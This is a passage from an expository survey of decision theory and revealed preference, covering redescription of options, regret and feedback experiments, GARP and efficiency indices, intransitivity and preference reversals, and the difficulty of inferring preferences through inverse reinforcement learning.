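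Mamou replies that decision theory assumes a description of the options that captures whatever matters to the agent. It doesn't determine whether that description is legitimate, and a separate theory should do so. This defends Hume's followers against the charge of contradiction, but they still cannot say whether Maurice is irrational until someone supplies that theory.

James Dreier, who wanted to rescue the Humean view, objected to Broome's rule because a reason that could justify Maurice's choices may not be Maurice's own reason. If Maurice had not noticed that his preferences ran in a circle, or had noticed but did not care which alternative he was refusing, his preferences really would be inconsistent. Dreier therefore suggested asking him whether he prefers staying home after refusing Rome to going mountaineering, even though he could never face that choice.

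Mamou doubts that this question is enough. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for a different reason. She loves skiing, and she enjoys Rome unless she could have stayed at home, in which case she gets homesick. For her we need to split the option of Rome rather than the option of home, and nothing in her story suggests that she would rather be at home than skiing. Dreier could ask about every possible split, but Mamou thinks this would require too many comparisons that people have never made.

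Baccelli and Mongin also prefer to ask what the agent cares about, though they doubt that Allais's choosers could tell us. Someone may say that she avoided B for fear of regret without thinking of "nothing with regret" as a separate outcome. Their more original objection is that redescriptions usually protect an axiom by making it compatible with whatever the agent chooses. Once we split home into two outcomes, Maurice's first two choices imply nothing about the third, so the axiom would also have held if he had stayed at home. They want a redescription under which the axiom, given the other choices, requires the puzzling one.

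That is a sensible demand on an explanation, but a redescription can be correct without meeting it. The woman who refuses tea really has learned that her acquaintance keeps cocaine, so we have to accept the new description. Once we do, her two choices no longer test the condition Sen had in mind.

Baccelli and Mongin find the best case for redescription in a problem of Daniel Ellsberg's. An urn holds one red ball and two others, each of which may be black or yellow. Many people would rather win $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is red than if it is black, but would rather win it if the ball is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow. The first preference suggests that they think red is more likely than black, and the second suggests the reverse.

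The redescription separates uncertainty about what is in the urn from uncertainty about which ball will be drawn. Suppose each of the two unknown balls is equally likely to be black or yellow, independently of the other. A bet on red has a 1/3 chance of winning whatever the urn contains, while a bet on black has a chance of 0, 1/3 or 2/3, which averages 1/3. Someone who dislikes this variation might score each bet by taking the square root of its chance of winning for each possible urn and averaging the results. Red scores 0.58 and black 0.49, while "black or yellow" scores 0.82 and "red or yellow" 0.80, so the rule predicts both preferences.

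This rule satisfies the sure-thing principle for each kind of uncertainty separately, but not for both together. It keeps only part of expected utility theory, but unlike redescribing the options to fit each choice, it makes predictions about urns that nobody has tried yet.

### Who decides what the options are

The argument about Maurice also depends on what we mean by "preference". Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends the behavioural reading, in which a preference only describes what someone chooses or would choose. She imagines drinking coffee one morning and tea the next, because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. Her flatmate knows she was not indifferent on either day. If he describes her options just as coffee and tea, her choices are inconsistent, so he needs to include the meeting in the description.

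On the behavioural reading, the modeller decides how finely to describe the options. Thoma thinks the description should include everything that could affect the person's choices in the situations the model covers. She adds that it must fit what the person believes or perceives about her options, so even this reading needs some information about the person's mind. For example, a meeting the flatmate had forgotten could not explain her choice.

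Mentalists disagree about what kind of mental state a preference is. The philosopher Daniel Hausman takes it to be an overall comparison that includes everything the agent considers relevant. Franz Dietrich and Christian List count a state as a preference if it plays the part of a desire in explaining what the agent does. On these views, what the options are depends on facts about the agent's mind, and a redescription is wrong if it draws distinctions that make no difference to her.

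Thoma objects that people often have no attitude to outcomes described as finely as the theory needs. Someone may want the taste of coffee and also want to stay calm, and choose without forming a preference about "coffee on a morning with an important meeting and enough milk for the flatmate". This is a good reason not to treat every preference in a model as a separate mental state. But the behavioural reading makes it harder to criticise a bad redescription. Suppose we claim that Maurice prefers staying home, having refused Rome, to going mountaineering. This claim can be true or false if preferences are judgements, but if they are choices, it describes a choice he could never make, so no behaviour could contradict it.

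A behavioural interpreter can still require a redescription to predict other choices. The flatmate's description implies that Thoma will drink tea before her next important meeting. Similarly, if Maurice is worried about cowardice, he should hesitate to turn down a diving trip to stay at home, and be readier to refuse mountaineering if nobody will ever know. If we redescribe staying at home only as different when the alternative is mountaineering, neither prediction follows.

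### Testing whether regret explains the choice

A redescription that names a cause predicts what happens when the cause is removed. The woman who refused tea should also refuse if a friend tells her about the cocaine and the host mentions only tea. Regret is easier to manipulate in an experiment, because it depends partly on finding out what the other option would have paid. If people know they won't learn the result of a gamble they reject, any tendency to choose it for fear of missing a win should weaken.

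Zeelenberg, Beattie and colleagues (1996) used this idea in three experiments in *Consequences of Regret Aversion*. Participants chose between a safer and a riskier gamble that were about equally attractive, and the experimenters varied which gambles' results participants would learn. If participants always learned the riskier gamble's result, but learned the safer one's only by choosing it, those who chose the safer gamble might find out that the riskier one would have turned out better. They could avoid this comparison by choosing the riskier gamble. If they always learned the safer gamble's result instead, they could avoid the comparison by choosing the safer one. Participants tended to choose whichever gamble protected them from regret, for losses as well as gains.

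This design also helps rule out curiosity as the explanation. In each condition, the protective choice reveals only one result and the other choice reveals both, so someone who just wanted to know more would have made the other choice.

Curiosity does seem to matter in other designs. *Feedback-induced attitudinal changes in risk preferences* (Nasioulas, Potier and colleagues, 2026) reports seven experiments with 540 people. In most of them, participants chose repeatedly between a sure number of points and a gamble, with feedback in some blocks of ten choices and none in others. Feedback made people take more risks but did not make them better at choosing the option with the higher average payoff. When the experimenters announced in advance whether there would be feedback, people who expected it took more risks already on the first choice, so they could not have learned to do so from the results.

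In some of the experiments, people learned only the result of the option they chose, and they still took more risks than without feedback. Regret cannot easily explain this, because those who took the sure points never learned how the gamble would have turned out. Nasioulas and colleagues attribute the effect in these experiments to curiosity, and suggest anticipated regret as an explanation only where people learned both results. An experimenter who only compared feedback with no feedback could therefore have mistaken curiosity for regret.

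In the Allais choices, the regret in the usual redescription is that of taking B and losing. Hiding B's result from those who reject it cannot remove this regret, because anyone who takes B knows what A would have paid. As Petit and colleagues point out, hiding the result protects those who take A from discovering that they missed 500 million. If fear of regret explains why people choose A, then promising to show everyone the ball should move some of them to B. It should also make D less comfortable, because ball 11 would now reveal that C would have paid. When everyone sees the ball, Baccelli and Mongin's completed list of regrets is the same for both choices, so if regret were the whole explanation, Allais's pattern should disappear.

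Petit and colleagues gave no feedback and tested the explanation indirectly. They reasoned that people with low self-esteem have more to fear from regret, and predicted that they would choose A more often than others but would not differ in choosing between C and D. The results fitted this prediction, with A chosen by 68% of those with low self-esteem and 59% of the rest, and C by about a quarter of each group. But the share who chose both A and D was 48% in one group and 43% in the other, so even if self-esteem does measure fear of regret, it accounts for little of the pattern.

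In *Regret theory and risk attitudes*, Somasundaram and Diecidue (2017) also varied feedback about the rejected option. They confirmed that people are averse to regret, but did not find the attitudes to risk that regret theory predicts. Together with the 1996 experiments, this supports the view that regret influences choice. None of these feedback experiments were designed to produce Allais's pattern, so they don't show that regret causes it.

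Experimenters can allow for regret and still test whether choices violate expected utility. They could count "nothing with regret" as a separate outcome, estimate its utility from one set of choices, and check whether that utility predicts another set. Experimenters must also decide which options count as the same when they test transitivity statistically or test language models, where the same option can appear in many wordings.

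## Testing whether people's choices are consistent

Economists who study shoppers usually decide which options count as the same before they look at the choices. They treat two baskets as the same if they contain the same quantities of the same goods, whatever else was on the shelves. Some purchase records then fit no ranking in which more is better, so a shopper can fail the consistency test.

### From purchases to a utility function

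In 1938, Samuelson proposed that a consumer who buys one basket when she could have afforded another reveals a preference for the one she bought. Under his "weak axiom", if she buys *x* when she could afford *y*, she should not buy *y* when she can afford *x*. The axiom compares only two baskets at a time, so testing it can miss longer cycles, in which she chooses *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*. Sydney Afriat solved the general problem for a finite list of purchases in 1967. Hal Varian later replaced Afriat's condition with the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, which researchers use today.

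A basket *x* is directly revealed preferred to *y* if the consumer bought *x* when *y* cost no more than *x*. It is revealed preferred to *y* if a chain of such comparisons leads from *x* to *y*. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if *x* is revealed preferred to *y*, she never buys *y* when *x* costs strictly less.

Suppose a woman buys 4 kilos of rice and 2 of beans when rice costs 2 a kilo and beans cost 1. When rice costs 1 and beans cost 2, she buys 2 kilos of rice and 4 of beans. At each set of prices, the two baskets would cost the following.

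| Basket | Cost when rice is 2 and beans 1 | Cost when rice is 1 and beans 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 rice, 2 beans | 10 (bought) | 8 |
| 2 rice, 4 beans | 8 | 10 (bought) |

Each time, she spent 10 when the other basket would have cost 8, so each basket is revealed preferred to the other and her choices violate GARP. She bought more of whichever good was more expensive.

Afriat proved that a record satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous utility function that values more of each good explains every purchase. To find such a function, we look for two numbers for each purchase: the utility *u* of the basket, and a positive number *λ* for how much an extra unit of money was worth to her at the time. For any two purchases *s* and *t*, the numbers must satisfy

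*u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + *λ*ₜ × (cost of basket *s* at the prices of *t* − amount spent at *t*).

In the example, this gives *u*₂ ≤ *u*₁ − 2*λ*₁ and *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ − 2*λ*₂. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −2(*λ*₁ + *λ*₂), which is impossible because both *λ*s are positive. When numbers that satisfy the inequalities exist, we can construct a utility function from them, though many other utility functions will usually fit the same purchases.

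The theorem assumes that more is better. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, point out that without some such restriction any record of purchases is consistent with maximising utility, because a consumer indifferent between all baskets might buy anything. The test also assumes that the woman's tastes stayed the same, that she knew the prices, and that a kilo of rice was the same good on both days. If the more expensive rice was also better, or she had different guests to feed, both purchases may have been sensible. A violation shows only that no single utility function over quantities of rice and beans explains both purchases.

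### Measuring the size of a violation

Someone who misjudges one basket by a penny and someone who buys at random can both violate GARP. To distinguish them, Afriat proposed the critical cost efficiency index. We choose a number *e* between 0 and 1, and count *x* as directly revealed preferred to *y* only if *y* would have cost no more than *e* times what the consumer paid for *x*. As *e* falls, fewer comparisons count and violations disappear. The index is the highest value of *e* at which none remain.

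The woman spent 10 each time and could have had the other basket for 8. If *e* is 0.9, her adjusted budget is 9 each time, so each basket is still revealed preferred to the other. If *e* is 0.8, her adjusted budget is 8. The other basket then never costs strictly less than the budget, so GARP holds and her index is 0.8.

Many papers take a score of 0.8 to mean that the consumer wasted 20% of her money. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that this makes sense only if she could have achieved the same goal for less money, and the papers do not specify the goal. It cannot be the utility her choices maximise, because her choices do not maximise any utility function.

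A more careful interpretation, which goes back to Afriat, is that the index measures how close she comes to maximising some utility function. Suppose the utility of *r* kilos of rice and *b* of beans is the smaller of 2*r* + *b* and *r* + 2*b*. Both of her baskets then have a utility of 8, and each time she could have got this utility by spending 8 instead of 10. With any other utility function that values more of each good, she could have saved at least as much on one of the two occasions. The index therefore measures the best available fit to her choices, but does not show whether she cared about this utility. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) also allows *e* to differ between purchases, which can help locate the inconsistency.

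Echenique also doubts that a higher score means a more rational person. He imagines Alice and Bob, who each have two sets of tastes. One set leads them to spend 90% of their money on the first of two goods, and the other leads them to spend 90% on the second. Alice has the same tastes in nine periods out of ten, while Bob's alternate. At the prices Echenique chooses, both score 0.8, because repeating a conflict does not lower the score. Houtman and Maks's alternative measure is the largest share of a person's choices that are consistent with one another. Alice would score 9 out of 10 and Bob 5 out of 10, but this measure would ignore how large each violation is.

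Another problem is that the index can be 1 despite a GARP violation when two baskets cost exactly the same. Suppose our shopper had bought 3 kilos of rice and 4 of beans at the second set of prices. This basket would have cost exactly 10 at the first set, as much as the basket she bought then, so her first basket is revealed preferred to it. She paid 11 for the new basket when the first one cost 8, so she violates GARP. But any *e* below 1 removes the first comparison, so her index is still 1. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) shows that an experimenter can avoid this by drawing prices at random from a continuous range, because exact ties then almost never occur.

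In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) proposed measuring how much money someone could make from a shopper's inconsistency. In the original example, a trader could buy each basket for 8 when she doesn't want it and sell it to her for 10 when she does. He would make 4, or 20% of the 20 she spends. Echenique and colleagues found many violations in food purchases, but most were small. Once they allowed for errors in the data, they could not reject the hypothesis that consumers were rational. The measure is above zero exactly when GARP fails, but Andrews notes that it can jump when a purchase changes only slightly.

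These measures usually rank people similarly. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, computed four of them for 1,055 people in southern China and found an average rank correlation of about 0.8 between measures. The choice of measure therefore often matters less than the set of budgets people choose from.

### Whether random choices would pass

Suppose someone has 10 to spend at each of the two sets of prices above, and picks a basket at random from those that use up the money. She violates GARP only if each basket she picks was also affordable at the other prices. A third of the baskets on each budget line are affordable at the other prices, so she fails only one time in nine. Passing this test is therefore very weak evidence that she maximises anything. If only her income changed and prices stayed the same, she could not fail.

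Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987 that researchers simulate random choosers on the budgets in their study and report the share that violate the axiom. This share is the test's power against random choice. It generally increases with the number of budgets and is higher when the budget lines cross near the middle.

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2014) reports an experiment with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. Each person made 25 choices online. On each screen, a sloping line showed the possible ways to divide points between two accounts, and the computer drew a new line at random each time. The slope set the relative price, which is the number of points in one account a person had to give up for a point in the other. At the end, the computer picked one round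 and paid €0.25 for each point in one of the two accounts, which were equally likely to be chosen.

The average efficiency index was 0.881, and 269 people, or 23%, had no GARP violations. Choi and colleagues also simulated 25,000 random choosers, who averaged 0.659 and all violated GARP. More than half of the real participants scored above 0.925, compared with about 5% of the simulated ones. This is strong evidence that most people were not choosing at random. It is less clear whether we should call them utility maximisers, because there is no theoretical standard for how close to 1 the index must be. Varian suggested a threshold of 0.95, which 45% of the participants exceeded.

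A perfect score can also come from poor choices. Someone who puts every point in the blue account maximises a utility function that counts only blue points, so she satisfies GARP. But when blue points cost more than red ones, she could get more points by choosing the red account, with the same chance of being paid. Choi and colleagues looked for such choices by adding to each person's record a copy with the two accounts swapped. The average index fell from 0.881 to 0.733. This stricter test assumes that people have no reason to care which account pays them, which is reasonable here but which GARP does not require.

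Choi and colleagues also found that a score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 18% more wealth among households whose finances they could study, after accounting for income, education and other characteristics. They concluded that the experiment measures an ability to make good decisions that also matters outside the laboratory.

The 2025 study by Chen and colleagues casts doubt on how general this ability is. Its 1,055 participants were regular customers of a supermarket chain that had recorded their purchases of meat and vegetables for 24 months. In the experiment, they made 22 choices between two accounts, much like the Dutch participants. The average index was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but people who scored higher in one were no more likely to score higher in the other. Among another 302 customers who faced three kinds of choice in an experiment,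 the rank correlations between their scores ranged from about 0.25 to 0.41. These results are hard to explain if consistency is a single general skill, though they don't refute the link with wealth.

The experiment and the supermarket also differ greatly in a way that the similar averages don't show. Chen and colleagues shuffled how each person divided spending between the two goods across the budgets from different rounds or months, so that the division no longer responded to prices. If a person's real choices are much more consistent than the shuffled ones, their response to prices helps explain the consistency. By this standard, 77% of people approximately maximised utility in the experiment, but only 23% did in the supermarket. However, this test may underrate some shoppers. If a shopper always spends nearly the same share of her budget on meat, shuffling barely changes her choices, so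 she could fail the test even though constant shares maximise a standard utility function.

Supermarket data also require stronger assumptions than laboratory data. Chen and colleagues had to group many products into "meat" and "vegetables", and to assume that preferences between the two did not depend on what else people bought. They found that the season, discounts and time of day affected consistency. Some apparent inconsistencies may therefore come from seasonal tastes or changes in quality.

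### Slips and changing tastes

GARP does not account for chance. Pooling repeated choices, as Davidson did, corrects for mistakes if a person has one stable ranking and gets each choice right more than half the time, but it can fail if her ranking changes.

Suppose a woman is in one of three states, each a third of the time. In the first, she ranks *a* above *b* above *c*, in the second *b* above *c* above *a*, and in the third *c* above *a* above *b*. She picks *a* over *b* in two of the states, *b* over *c* in two, and *c* over *a* in two. When her choices are pooled, the majority preferences form a cycle, although her preferences are transitive at every moment.

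Still, transitive rankings limit how strong a circle of this kind can be. Each one can agree with at most two of the three choices around the circle, so the frequencies of the three choices can add up to at most 2, as they do here. If she made each choice 80% of the time, they would add up to 2.4. Her preferences would then have to be circular in at least 40% of her states, since only a circular state can contribute 3 to the sum.

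This distinction matters for the best-known evidence of circular preferences. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Tversky used five gambles. The first gave a 7/24 chance of winning $5, and each later gamble raised the chance by 1/24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents, so the last gave an 11/24 chance of $4. He showed the chances as shaded parts of a disc, which made those of neighbouring gambles hard to tell apart. He expected people to ignore these small differences and choose the larger prize, but to notice the large difference between the first and last gambles and choose the better chance. If so, they would prefer each gamble to the next but also prefer the last to the first.

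From 18 Harvard students, Tversky selected eight who had shown signs of this pattern in a preliminary session. Over the following sessions, he gave each of them every pair twenty times. For most of the eight, the options they chose more often in each pair formed a circle. Because of how he selected the students, we can't infer much from the result about how common such choices are.

In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), the psychologists Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued that researchers should test whether any mixture of transitive rankings could produce the observed choice frequencies, rather than whether the majority choices are transitive. Majority choices among five gambles can form a circle even if a person's preferences are always transitive. Each ranking can agree with four of the five choices around the circle, so a person who switches between rankings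 could make each of those choices up to 80% of the time. Regenwetter and his colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and more than twenty other studies, and found that many of the results reported as intransitive were consistent with transitive preferences.

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum replied in the same year that frequencies alone can also hide circular preferences. Suppose that half the time someone prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, and the other half she has the reverse preferences. Her preferences are never transitive, but she chooses each option from each pair half the time, as someone with randomly changing transitive rankings might. Birnbaum also objected that the statistical tests treated repeated answers as independent. If someone's tastes change slowly, two answers given close together will be more alike than two given far apart.

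Birnbaum instead asks each question twice within a short block and looks at whole patterns of answers. If a person's tastes stay the same within the block, any difference between her two answers to a question comes from a slip. If each answer has an independent chance *e* of being a slip, she contradicts herself on a question with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*), so if she contradicts herself 32% of the time, *e* is 0.2.

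With this error rate, someone who ranks *a* above *b* above *c* will choose *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a* 12.8% of the time. They will make this circular set of choices twice in the same block only 1.6% of the time, compared with 26% for someone whose preferences really are circular in this way. The design can therefore distinguish slips, changing tastes and circular preferences, provided tastes are stable within a block and people do not remember their earlier answers. Birnbaum's own experiments of this kind found few people with circular preferences, so he largely agreed with Regenwetter and his colleagues about the conclusion, and their dispute was mainly about how to establish it.

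### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on another

Other apparent cycles come from asking about preferences in two ways. In the early 1970s, psychologists offered people a choice between a bet with a high chance of a modest prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but set a higher selling price on the riskier one. If a higher price means a stronger preference, these responses contradict each other.

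The economists David Grether and Charles Plott doubted that the result was relevant to economics. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they listed thirteen possible explanations and designed experiments to rule out as many as they could. For example, people may not think hard when no money is at stake, so some participants played for real money. People may choose arbitrarily when they are indifferent, so participants could say they did not care. People may ask a high price out of a habit of bargaining, so in one experiment Grether and Plott avoided the language of selling and asked what exact amount of money would be as good as the bet.

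One of their pairs offered a 35/36 chance of winning $4, otherwise losing $1, and an 11/36 chance of winning $16, otherwise losing $1.50. The two bets are worth almost the same on average, about $3.86 and $3.85. When participants chose the safer bet, they still put a higher price on the long shot about 56% of the time without real stakes and about 70% of the time with them. The opposite reversal was much rarer, so carelessness does not explain the pattern well.

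Fioretti (2009), in *Either, Or. Exploration of an Emerging Decision Theory*, attributes the reversals to people looking mainly at the chance of winning when they choose and mainly at the prize when they set a price. He concludes that preferences are neither stable nor coherent and that no utility function exists. This conclusion goes further than the experiments require, because people's choices contradict their stated prices only if we treat those prices as true measures of value.

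Grether and Plott tried to give participants an incentive to state their lowest selling prices truthfully. After a participant named her price, they drew an offer at random. If the offer was at least as high as her price, she sold the bet for that amount, and otherwise she played the bet. Naming too high or too low a price could therefore only hurt her. However, Edi Karni and Zvi Safra pointed out in 1987 that this argument assumes that her preferences satisfy independence. If they don't, she may do best by naming a price that differs from what the bet is worth to her, even if her preferences are transitive.

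*The Causes of Preference Reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 1990) describes a later experiment that separates intransitive choices from mispricing. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet but prices it at $3 and the long shot at $5. The experimenter also asks her to choose between each bet and $4 for certain. If she prefers the long shot to $4 and $4 to the safer bet, her choices are intransitive, because she also chose the safer bet over the long shot. If she takes the $4 instead of the long shot, she has overpriced the long shot, and her choices may be transitive. Only about a tenth of the reversals involved intransitive choices, and overpricing of the long shot explained most of the rest. The reversals are therefore much weaker evidence that people's choices are intransitive, but they are still a serious problem for inferring utilities from prices.

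### Noise and the common-ratio effect

Random error can also look like a systematic violation of independence. In a 1979 study, Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, and between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. The second pair is the first with all the chances divided by four, so anyone who maximises expected utility should make the same choice in both. But 80% of people took the certain 3,000 in the first choice, while 65% took the chance of 4,000 in the second, a pattern economists call the common-ratio effect.

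Dividing the chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so a mistake loses less utility and may be more likely. In a standard model of error, which Choi and colleagues also used to simulate imperfect choosers, the logarithm of the odds of choosing the better option is proportional to its advantage in utility. Suppose a woman prefers the certain 3,000 and takes it 80% of the time. Her odds of 4 to 1 fall to the fourth root of 4, or about 1.4 to 1, in the second choice, so she takes the safer gamble only 59% of the time. She then shows the common-ratio effect 33% of the time and the opposite pattern 12% of the time, although her underlying preferences satisfy independence.

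Noise of this kind would bring one person's choices close to an even split but not past it. It could still reverse the majority in a group. If 80 people slightly prefer the safer gamble, 20 strongly prefer the riskier one, and noise makes the 80 pick at random in the second choice, only about 40 of the 100 will pick the safer gamble.

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tested whether any of the common-ratio effect remains after accounting for noise. They asked 900 people online how large a prize would have to be to make them indifferent between the two options, once with the original chances and once with the reduced ones. Independence implies that the two answers should be the same. Noise makes each answer less precise, but it should not push the second systematically above or below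 the first if errors are as likely to be too high as too low. They found no systematic difference between the answers. When the same people simply chose between options, noise could produce the common-ratio effect.

This is good evidence that the usual choice experiments cannot establish a violation of independence on their own. But it depends on assumptions about error, and on the assumption that valuations reveal the same preferences as choices, which Grether and Plott's results give some reason to doubt. The explanation also does not apply directly to the Allais choices. If independence holds, the difference in expected utility between the options is the same in both Allais choices, so the same model of error predicts equally many mistakes in each. Errors could explain the Allais pattern only if something else, such as the ease of evaluating a certain sum, made them more likely in one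 choice than in the other.

### Asking people whether they made a mistake

Statistical models can help estimate how often people make mistakes, but not whether people would regard a particular violation as a mistake. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked people this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). Participants first read plain statements of several axioms, including transitivity and independence, and decided which ones they wanted their choices to follow. These decisions had consequences, because the experimenters could use an axiom that a participant had accepted to select the lottery she received. Participants then chose between lotteries. If their choices violated an axiom they had accepted, the experimenters showed them the conflict, and they could change their choices, give up the axiom or leave both as they were.

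Many participants accepted the axioms, and when their choices had broken one, they more often changed the choices than gave up the axiom. To check whether people would accept any rule an experimenter presented, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered rules that contradicted the axioms, and far fewer people accepted them. Participants might still have revised their choices because they felt the experimenters expected it, and the method assumes that they understood the abstract rules as well as they understood the lotteries.

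Nielsen and Rehbeck's results support Davidson's claim that everyone already subscribes to the rules of decision theory, at least for many people and many axioms. They also show that an experimenter can test this claim. If a participant accepts transitivity and corrects a circular choice, that choice was a mistake by her own standards. But if another participant rejects independence after seeing what it requires, we have no reason to treat her violations of it as mistakes, and an interpreter who corrected them would misrepresent what she wants.

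## Inferring preferences when the way of choosing is unknown

Nielsen and Rehbeck could ask their participants which choices were mistakes. An observer who has only the choices must infer both what a person wants and how well she pursues it. Economists usually make an assumption about how well she pursues it. Computer scientists who want machines to learn people's goals by watching them have studied what happens when that assumption is wrong or missing.

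### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act so that it collects as much reward as possible. The reward is a number assigned to each action in each situation, and it plays the role of utility. Inverse reinforcement learning, for which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms in 2000, infers the reward an agent is pursuing from its behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, liken it to revealed preference and distinguish two uses. An engineer may use it to make a robot copy a skilled driver, in which case the inferred reward can differ from what the driver cares about as long as the robot drives well. Someone may also use it to learn what the driver cares about, and then any such difference is an error.

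To infer an agent's preferences from her choices, an observer needs a model of how behaviour depends on reward. The simplest model is that the agent always takes the best action. Another, often called noisy rationality, allows for errors and can produce the common-ratio effect. In this model, the logarithm of the agent's odds of choosing one option over another is *β* times the difference in their value, where *β* measures how reliably she picks the better option. For example, if a woman chooses tea over coffee 80% of the time, her odds are 4 to 1, so *β* times the difference in value between tea and coffee is the logarithm of 4, or about 1.39.

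If *β* is positive, she prefers tea, and the size of *β* only sets the unit of value. If *β* were negative, she would tend to pick whatever she valued less, and the same 80% would mean she prefers coffee. Researchers assume *β* is positive, but they cannot learn this from her choices.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how general this problem is. They use "planner" to mean whatever turns a person's reward function into her behaviour, including all her biases and mistakes. They assume, in the observer's favour, that he knows what she would do in every possible situation. He then looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce this behaviour.

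Suppose she always drinks coffee in the morning and tea in the evening. At least three explanations fit.

| Planner | Reward in the morning | Reward in the evening |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | Coffee 1, tea 0 | Coffee 0, tea 1 |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | Coffee −1, tea 0 | Coffee 0, tea −1 |
| Has coffee in the morning and tea in the evening, whatever the reward | Anything | Anything |

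A friend who wants to bring her the drink she likes in the morning should bring coffee if the first explanation is right and tea if the second is. If the third is right, he can't infer from her behaviour what to bring.

The last row also proves the theorem. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces the behaviour from the reward, because a planner can ignore the reward. Watching her for longer would not help us choose between the three explanations, since they agree about everything she will ever do. Paying her would not help either. If she accepts a euro to drink tea one morning, the second explanation is that she dislikes euros too and still does whatever she considers worst. Without the assumption that the agent is rational, even her ranking of the options can be reversed, whereas with it only her credences and utilities could vary.

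Acting on the wrong explanation can leave the person worse off. Suppose all rewards lie between −1 and 1. If the friend brings coffee and she values coffee at −1 and tea at 1, she gets 2 less than she would have with tea. If he tosses a coin, she loses 1 on average whichever drink she prefers, and no other rule guarantees a smaller loss. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to extend this to longer sequences of decisions. Whatever an assistant does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

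### Why the simplest explanation does not help

A natural objection is that it is strange to suppose a woman always does what she likes least, and that we should prefer a simpler hypothesis. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Here *K* denotes this length, π the person's behaviour, and (*p*, *R*) any planner and reward that fit that behaviour.

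1. A program that produces *p* and *R* needs only a short addition to produce π, because it just has to apply *p* to *R*. So *K*(π) is at most *K*(*p*, *R*) + *a*, for some small number *a*.
2. A program that produces π needs only a short addition to produce a planner that ignores the reward and always does π, together with a reward of zero for everything. The complexity of this pair is at most *K*(π) + *b*, for some small *b*.
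3. The complexity of the pair that ignores reward is therefore at most *K*(*p*, *R*) + *a* + *b*, whichever fitting pair we compare it with.

The same reasoning applies to a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward, paired with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person would do and 0 to everything else. This pair makes her perfectly rational but explains nothing, just as redescribing the options without limit does. Armstrong and Mindermann call such pairs degenerate. A programmer can reverse a sensible explanation just by adding a minus sign to both the planner and the reward, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original.

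They also conjecture that any explanation people would accept is more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify, for instance, how far an irrelevant number raises what people will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to specify which choices are errors, and people disagree about that. Paul Slovic and Tversky asked about Allais's problem in 1974, and people gave different answers about what was rational. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The case for the conjecture is informal. But even if it is false, the reversed explanation is still a problem, because no further observation can break a near tie between two explanations that make the same predictions.

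The argument depends on measuring complexity by program length, which varies with the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol and all the others are very long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to languages in which operations such as applying a planner or changing a sign take little code. This restriction seems fair for any language that wasn't designed to favour a particular explanation. Penalising slow programs doesn't rule out the degenerate pairs, since a planner that ignores reward runs about as fast as a program that just produces the behaviour. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the degenerate pairs described so far, but one could build others that ignore reward in some situations and invent a reward in the rest.

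Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational, that nobody could derive from behaviour alone. People must share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Davidson's principle of charity would be one such assumption.

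Examining an agent's internal workings can help us infer its preferences, but this also requires assumptions. In one example, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and can call or fold. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob win, though he has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and expect to win because of the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose because of his confidence. If we could read her decision procedure and found that it considered only the cards and called when her chance of winning was above one half, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would first have to know which of her internal states represented the cards.

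### Biases that the observer names or learns

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman made the model of planning more realistic by allowing for agents who may have false beliefs or give too much weight to immediate rewards. Their program infers an agent's bias and preferences together.

Suppose a man divides the value of any meal by 1 plus the number of minutes until he gets it. A doughnut is worth 6 to him and lunch at a vegetarian café is worth 10. One doughnut shop is 7 minutes away. The café is 11 minutes away in the other direction, and the route to it passes a second doughnut shop after 8 minutes. When he sets out, the café is worth 10/12, or 0.83, and a doughnut from the nearer shop is worth 6/8, or 0.75, so he heads for the café. When he reaches the door of the second shop, he goes in, because a doughnut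 is now worth 6 and the café, still 3 minutes away, is worth only 10/4, or 2.5.

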